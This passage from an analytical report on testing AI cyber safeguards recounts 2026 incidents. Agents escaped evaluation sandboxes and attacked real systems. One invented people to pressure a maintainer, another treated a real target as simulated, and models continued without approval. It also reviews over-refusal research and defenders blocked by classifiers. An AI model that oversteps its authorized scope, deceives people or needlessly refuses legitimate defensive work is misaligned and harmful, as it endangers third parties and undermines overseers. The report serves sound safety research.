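METR's investigation was limited. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with this work until the company switched them off for the investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI restricted the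 review to July 7–13. METR gives June 26 as the start date but says nearly all its transcripts came from July 7 or later. With either start date, the review reveals little about how OpenAI handled earlier warnings.

### Earlier warnings

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warning signs that preceded the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the shared service, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

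The service crashed on July 4. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents regained access to the internet the next day.

OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Monitoring had produced useful alerts in June and early July, but OpenAI had no rule requiring it to keep the tests stopped until it knew the environment could contain these models.

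### Would the production safeguards have worked?

OpenAI later checked some of its production safeguards against the evaluation. It says its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. A separate system, in which another model reviews risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tried. With the scaffold and instructions from its public products, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside a task's scope.

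This comes close to a stand-in test, since OpenAI tested the safeguards from its public models on past attacks largely by an unreleased model. But it did not publish the classifiers' block rate, the number of sessions or how early the first flag would have come. Flagging most of the dangerous actions might not be enough if a missed one gave an agent what it needed. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, though assessing the classifiers was outside its remit.

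### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations in six runs, the earliest in April. The models had no misuse classifiers or monitoring, but they had their usual safety training.

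The models were attempting capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic's prompt described a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment did have internet access, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out of it.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
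|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, one of them at a security company | Suspected it was on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
| An internal test model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Recognized that the system was real and stopped |

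The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison. A stand-in without safety training might be less likely to stop on its own.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a developer could read thousands of transcripts and find nothing wrong. The two organizations that Anthropic had been able to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions either. OpenAI (2026) reports a similar incident with one of its own models, also in an Irregular test with an accidental internet connection. The model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target.

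### AISI's runs on the open internet

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure what the models could do. It tested seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found, and Sol used an access token that another company's model had left in public.

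In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The team was using general monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.

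Hard tasks were probably part of the cause here too. Mistakes in some prompts made it seem that an agent couldn't succeed without going outside the exercise, but agents also went outside it when they had the instructions they needed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. However, the prompt had identified the networks they could attack and listed some systems as off limits. Clearer instructions might help, but a developer can't count on them to contain a stand-in.

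### The same behavior in a simulation

Outside testers saw similar behavior from GPT-6 Astra against simulated targets. OpenAI's system card describes these tests, according to the security company Socket's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, against open-source maintainers. It also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a human's approval.

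Socket argues that these findings undercut the view that Astra behaves far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident supports this. The test measures whether models go out of bounds when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48.2% of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

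Astra may well go out of bounds less often than Sol but still do so sometimes. OpenAI's test covers a kind of misbehavior the company had just studied closely, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind specifically. Outside testers saw Astra continue without approval, so the 0.0% isn't a reliable basis for deciding how tightly to contain it.

### Halting and restarting the tests

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on July 20 and all use of the research model by July 25. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, which are emulated computers separate from the machine underneath, and has added two independent layers of network controls. It also monitors agents' written reasoning more widely. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious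 alert is false.

OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight. The requirement to pause may matter more, because staff had received an alert in June and let the run continue.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and said it would monitor transcripts continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards to its environment. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and it is introducing live monitoring and checking that tasks can be solved as intended.

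Outside testing of cyber capabilities has continued, as Irregular's assessment of Astra shows. OpenAI is letting its own suspended work restart case by case, with restrictions on the network and prompts.

### Realism and containment

Cutting off internet access makes a test safer, but it can also make a model look less capable than it would be if an attacker used it. The model can't download a tool it needs, read about a new vulnerability or try to deceive a real person. A developer can supply copies of common tools and websites, and simulated people to deceive, but only for the approaches it anticipated.

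Isolation is less of a drawback when the purpose is to test a classifier. The test requires realistic commands and outputs, which the developer can record in a sealed range and replay later. Without web access, sessions that would have involved a lot of online research will look different, but an exploit for the photo viewer will probably look much the same.

A live test of blocking is riskier. If only the classifier keeps the stand-in from doing harm, nothing stops the attacks it misses, and those are the attacks the developer most wants to learn about. The range therefore has to be safe even if the classifier fails completely.

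The danger also depends heavily on the setup. At Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test, about 42 of 200 runs would include unsanctioned actions. At the rate in Anthropic's review, the chance of any breach in 200 runs would be less than 1%. A stand-in deliberately made more capable could be more dangerous than either figure suggests, because the skills that make it useful would also help it escape and do more damage afterward. A range that has contained the current model may not contain a stand-in for the next one.

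Developers can reduce this risk by giving the stand-in only the skills the test requires. To check whether a classifier recognizes finished exploits, they could use a model that writes exploits from descriptions of known flaws, with no network access and only a few steps per task. They would still need a persistent agent with a full set of tools to test the classifier on an attack lasting many hours, and a much more secure test range to contain that agent.

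## Whether a safeguard can tell defence from attack, February to November 2026

A developer who runs a stand-in against a safeguard counts the harmful tasks the safeguard lets through and the legitimate ones it blocks. Someone must first decide which tasks are harmful. This can be harder than running the test, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things.

Experts disagreed about whether the best-known case of 2026 was a safeguard failure. Anthropic treated the method that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 as a minor bypass of its safeguards. The security expert Katie Moussouris described the same work as experts asking for help to find and patch bugs. She called the result "the model working as intended" for defence, in a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

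### Judging a request by its content

In February 2026, Linder, Segal and colleagues proposed in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that developers ignore a user's stated purpose and look at what the request would accomplish. The team, most of whom worked at Irregular, argue that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from a prompt, since an attacker has every reason to hide it. In one of their examples, three frontier models refused to collect credentials from cloud storage and erase the logs, then agreed to the same actions when the request had a different introduction.

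Their framework rates a request on five criteria:

| Criterion | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would take |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users would ask for this |

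A model that looks for bugs in the photo viewer's code at a user's request would make a minimal contribution to an attack. If it also wrote an exploit, its contribution would be meaningful. If the user also had it find people who run the viewer and attack them, the model would be doing nearly all the work of the attack.

Experts arrived at these criteria by writing and rating a collection of prompts, then looking for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. One comparison is between a request to make software start automatically on Windows and a request to do the same on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods, puts both under the same technique. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, less complex and more common, because ordinary programs routinely start this way.

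The framework lets the developer decide what to refuse. The strictest of three example policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest safer ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought the request contributed almost nothing to an attack. The other two policies would allow it.

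Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their method rates each prompt separately, so an attacker could split an attack into parts that all get low ratings. They also relied on experts to rate the prompts by hand, whereas a working safeguard would have to rate them automatically.

Labels based on content have a practical advantage in stand-in tests. No employer or client has given a stand-in permission to attack anything, so its recorded sessions can't show whether the work was authorized. A developer can instead label a task once by its content and use that label with every stand-in.

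### The case for relying on authorization

The content of a request leaves out the owner's permission, which often determines whether breaking into a system is a job or a crime.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that models should be able to act on permission, which they note is explicit and auditable in real security work. The team, from Scale AI, studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for those about analyzing malware.

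Their own results show that a sentence in the prompt is a poor way to convey permission. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. Because those prompts might also have asked for more sensitive things, the team reworded the refused ones without the claim, and the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to treat claims of authorization as a warning sign because attackers often make them.

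Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, conclude that an agent can't reliably verify authorization, since even documents are easy to forge. They suggest that the agent decide based on the target instead. It would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power grid or transportation systems, and always agree to attack obvious practice targets. Everything else, which includes most security work, would depend on context. In one test with realistic targets from the always-refuse group, agents examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

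A rule based on targets would be awkward to test with a stand-in. A cyber range is a practice target, so a safeguard that recognized the range would correctly allow every attack on it. The developer would have to make the range look like a real hospital or power company to find out whether the safeguard blocks anything.

Under vetted access, a developer checks the account, rather than the prompt, to establish whether a user has permission. Linder and colleagues suggest combining this check with their ratings, so that a developer could allow riskier content for users it has verified more thoroughly.

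### Scoring how close an output comes to an attack

In November, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, published a benchmark that measures both what models refuse and whether their work succeeds. The team came from Columbia University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and depthfirst. They chose 430 vulnerabilities, mostly real ones from public collections, and made three separate tasks from each:

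- *Analysis*: find and explain a vulnerability in the code, without a description of it.
- *PoC*: use the code and a description of the vulnerability to write a PoC.
- *Exploit*: use the same material to write an exploit.

Saebo and colleagues count every analysis task as safe and every exploit task as risky. PoCs are harder to classify because some only crash a program, while others nearly complete an attack. Three security experts therefore gave each PoC a Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving a correct but minimal PoC. Applied to the photo viewer, the levels would look roughly like this:

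| Level | What the picture with the overlong caption does | PoCs in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crashes the viewer | 99 |
| 2 | Lets the sender change a small part of the viewer's memory | 58 |
| 3 | Lets the sender control which instructions the viewer runs next | 80 |
| 4 | Runs the sender's command on the computer | 193 |

The experts ignored any stated purpose, as Linder and colleagues recommend. Saebo and colleagues used the majority score, or a rounded average if all three scores differed. For their main results, they treated levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, which gave 587 safe tasks and 703 risky ones.

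To check the scores, they asked two open-weight models to build exploits with and without a working PoC:

| Exploits built | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without PoC | With PoC | MiMo V2.6 Pro, without PoC | With PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, 24 tasks | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Level 4, 27 tasks | 15 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

The models also used far fewer tokens with a PoC from level 3 or 4. The check included 12 tasks at level 1 and 13 at level 2. Neither model succeeded on the nine level-1 tasks that the team added for this purpose, even with a PoC. Saebo and colleagues report that usefulness jumps between levels 2 and 3, which supports drawing the line there.

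The evidence is stronger for level 4 than for level 3, where DeepSeek's three extra successes could easily be chance. A large effect at level 4 is expected, because a level-4 PoC by definition completes most of the attacker's work. The check is still useful because the experts assigned the scores by judgment, and it shows that a PoC with the top score does save an attacker work. How much it saves depends on the attacker's model. MiMo could already exploit 21 of the 27 level-4 vulnerabilities without the PoC, so withholding it would have made a difference on only about five.

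### Ten models on the same tasks

Saebo and colleagues ran seven closed and three open-weight models on all 1,290 tasks. They could automatically check the models' work on 401 of them, mostly by running it against vulnerable and patched copies of the program.

For the closed models, 99.5% of refusals came from the company's filters or from rerouting to another model, rather than from the model itself. The benchmark therefore mostly tests the safeguards around these models. This wasn't a stand-in test, because the safeguards were built to protect these same models.

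| Model | Refused PoCs, levels 1–2 | Refused PoCs, levels 3–4 | Completed risky tasks, where checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3% to 63.6% |

The five models in the first row refused every risky request, but also 28% to 62% of the safe requests. Astra had the lowest rate and refused only 5 of the 430 analysis tasks, so nearly all the safe requests it refused were for harmless PoCs. Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, which means it also refused almost half the requests to find and explain a vulnerability.

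None of the safeguards separated dangerous PoCs from harmless ones well. Saebo and colleagues measure this with refusal quality, which is the share of safe requests allowed plus the share of risky requests refused, minus 1. Perfect decisions would score 1, and allowing everything would score 0. Astra scored highest, at 0.724, but a rule that allowed every analysis task and refused everything else would have scored 0.733 without considering how dangerous any PoC was.

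Opus 4.8 was more likely to refuse harmless PoCs than dangerous ones. Many of the harmless ones crash a program by corrupting its memory. That may look more like hacking than a level 4 PoC, which can be just a short, ordinary-looking web request. Saebo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The results depend heavily on where the line between safe and risky falls. Astra's safeguards stopped about 1% of safe requests if every PoC counts as risky, and 51% if every PoC counts as safe. The safeguards made the same decisions in both cases, so a developer could make them look excellent or nearly useless to defenders by reporting only one figure.

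Refusals also sometimes came too late. In 12 tasks, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working PoC or exploit in its workspace before the refusal. An attacker running the agent on their own computer could have kept the file.

The team also tried adding an unverified claim of legitimate purpose to the requests for 50 of the vulnerabilities. This had little effect on three of the five models tested. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but became less useful to defenders, allowing at most 51% of safe requests (37% in one version) instead of 53%. GPT-5.6 Terra became more useful to attackers, refusing between 21% and 51% of risky requests instead of 55%. These are single runs on a small set, but they support Linder and colleagues' advice not to rely on stated intent.

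The open-weight models completed 62% to 68% of the safe tasks that the team could check, and almost as large a share of the risky ones. For attacks of this difficulty, a criminal refused by a closed model can switch to an open one. But the benchmark uses known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards protect against attacks that only the strongest closed models could carry out.

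### When the experts disagree

When two experts scored the same PoC, they gave it the same level only 52.5% of the time. Many of the disagreements were small, and in 82.4% of comparisons both experts put the PoC on the same side of the line between safe and risky. In the other 17.6%, one expert would have wanted a safeguard to block a PoC that the other would have allowed.

Disagreement between experts limits how precisely anyone can measure a safeguard that tries to tell risky PoCs from safe ones. Suppose two experts each call 273 of the 430 PoCs risky but disagree about 76 of the 430 (17.6%), with each calling 38 risky that the other calls safe. A classifier that followed the first expert's labels perfectly would block 235 of the 273 PoCs that the second considers risky, or 86%. It would also block 38 of the 157 that the second considers safe, an apparent false-alarm rate of 24%.

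The apparent miss rate of 14% would come entirely from the labels. A developer who tested with a stronger stand-in might see a real drop of ten percentage points in the block rate, but the drop would be hard to interpret if different experts had labelled the two tests. Using the same labels for both stand-ins removes much of this problem. The comparison would then be more trustworthy than either block rate alone, unless the stronger stand-in's successes included more of the disputed tasks.

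A majority vote also reduces errors. If each expert independently misclassified about 10% of PoCs, pairs would disagree about as often as these did, but a majority of three would be wrong only about 3% of the time. The real error rate is probably higher, because a vague description is likely to mislead all three experts in the same way.

Disagreement between experts about labels matters less when evaluating a crude safeguard. A safeguard that blocks every PoC has a 100% block rate whichever expert is right, and only its false-alarm rate depends on the labels. A safeguard that makes finer distinctions would be more useful but is harder to evaluate.

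A benchmark can avoid some disputes by excluding the questions that cause them. For *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 300 questions from a security forum, kept the 150 that all three accepted after discussion, and divided these equally into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. One high-risk question came from someone who said they were testing their own website and asked about getting around a limit on login attempts. The experts labeled it by the capability requested, despite the stated purpose.

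The team put the questions directly to eight models. On a subset of 25 questions from each group, the models fully answered 199 of 200 benign requests and 102 of 200 high-risk ones. On all 50 ambiguous questions, they fully answered 301 of 400 requests. The experts had agreed on the most help a model could safely give for each question, which was a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. But the team used these judgments to choose the questions, not to score the models, so the figure for ambiguous questions is neither a block rate nor a false-alarm rate. A developer who drops ambiguous or disputed cases from a stand-in test will get clearer results but learn less about the requests that a safeguard is most likely to get wrong.

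### Defenders locked out at Hugging Face

A false alarm can block a defender who is responding to an attack. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team needed to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the logs to frontier models through commercial services. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests.

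The first disclosure didn't name the models. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and said they had refused "a large part of that work." Anthropic lists malware analysis as a benign use that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, so at least some of these refusals were probably mistakes by the company's own standard.

The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. It finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually have taken days. Hugging Face's account shows that over-blocking can interrupt an emergency response. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much damage it does, because the company hasn't published how many requests the safeguards blocked or how much time it lost. A company without the hardware or staff to run a large model itself might have lost much more time.

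Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own systems, which also keeps stolen credentials and attack data from leaving the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that teams planning to use a commercial model should test it on real malicious files before an emergency.

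Developers could run the same check by replaying a stand-in's attacks alongside the work of people responding to them, including the logs, malware and exploit code that responders have to examine. Both sets of sessions would contain many of the same commands, so a classifier that reacts only to the commands would flag both. The harmless coding requests often used to measure false alarms would not reveal this problem.
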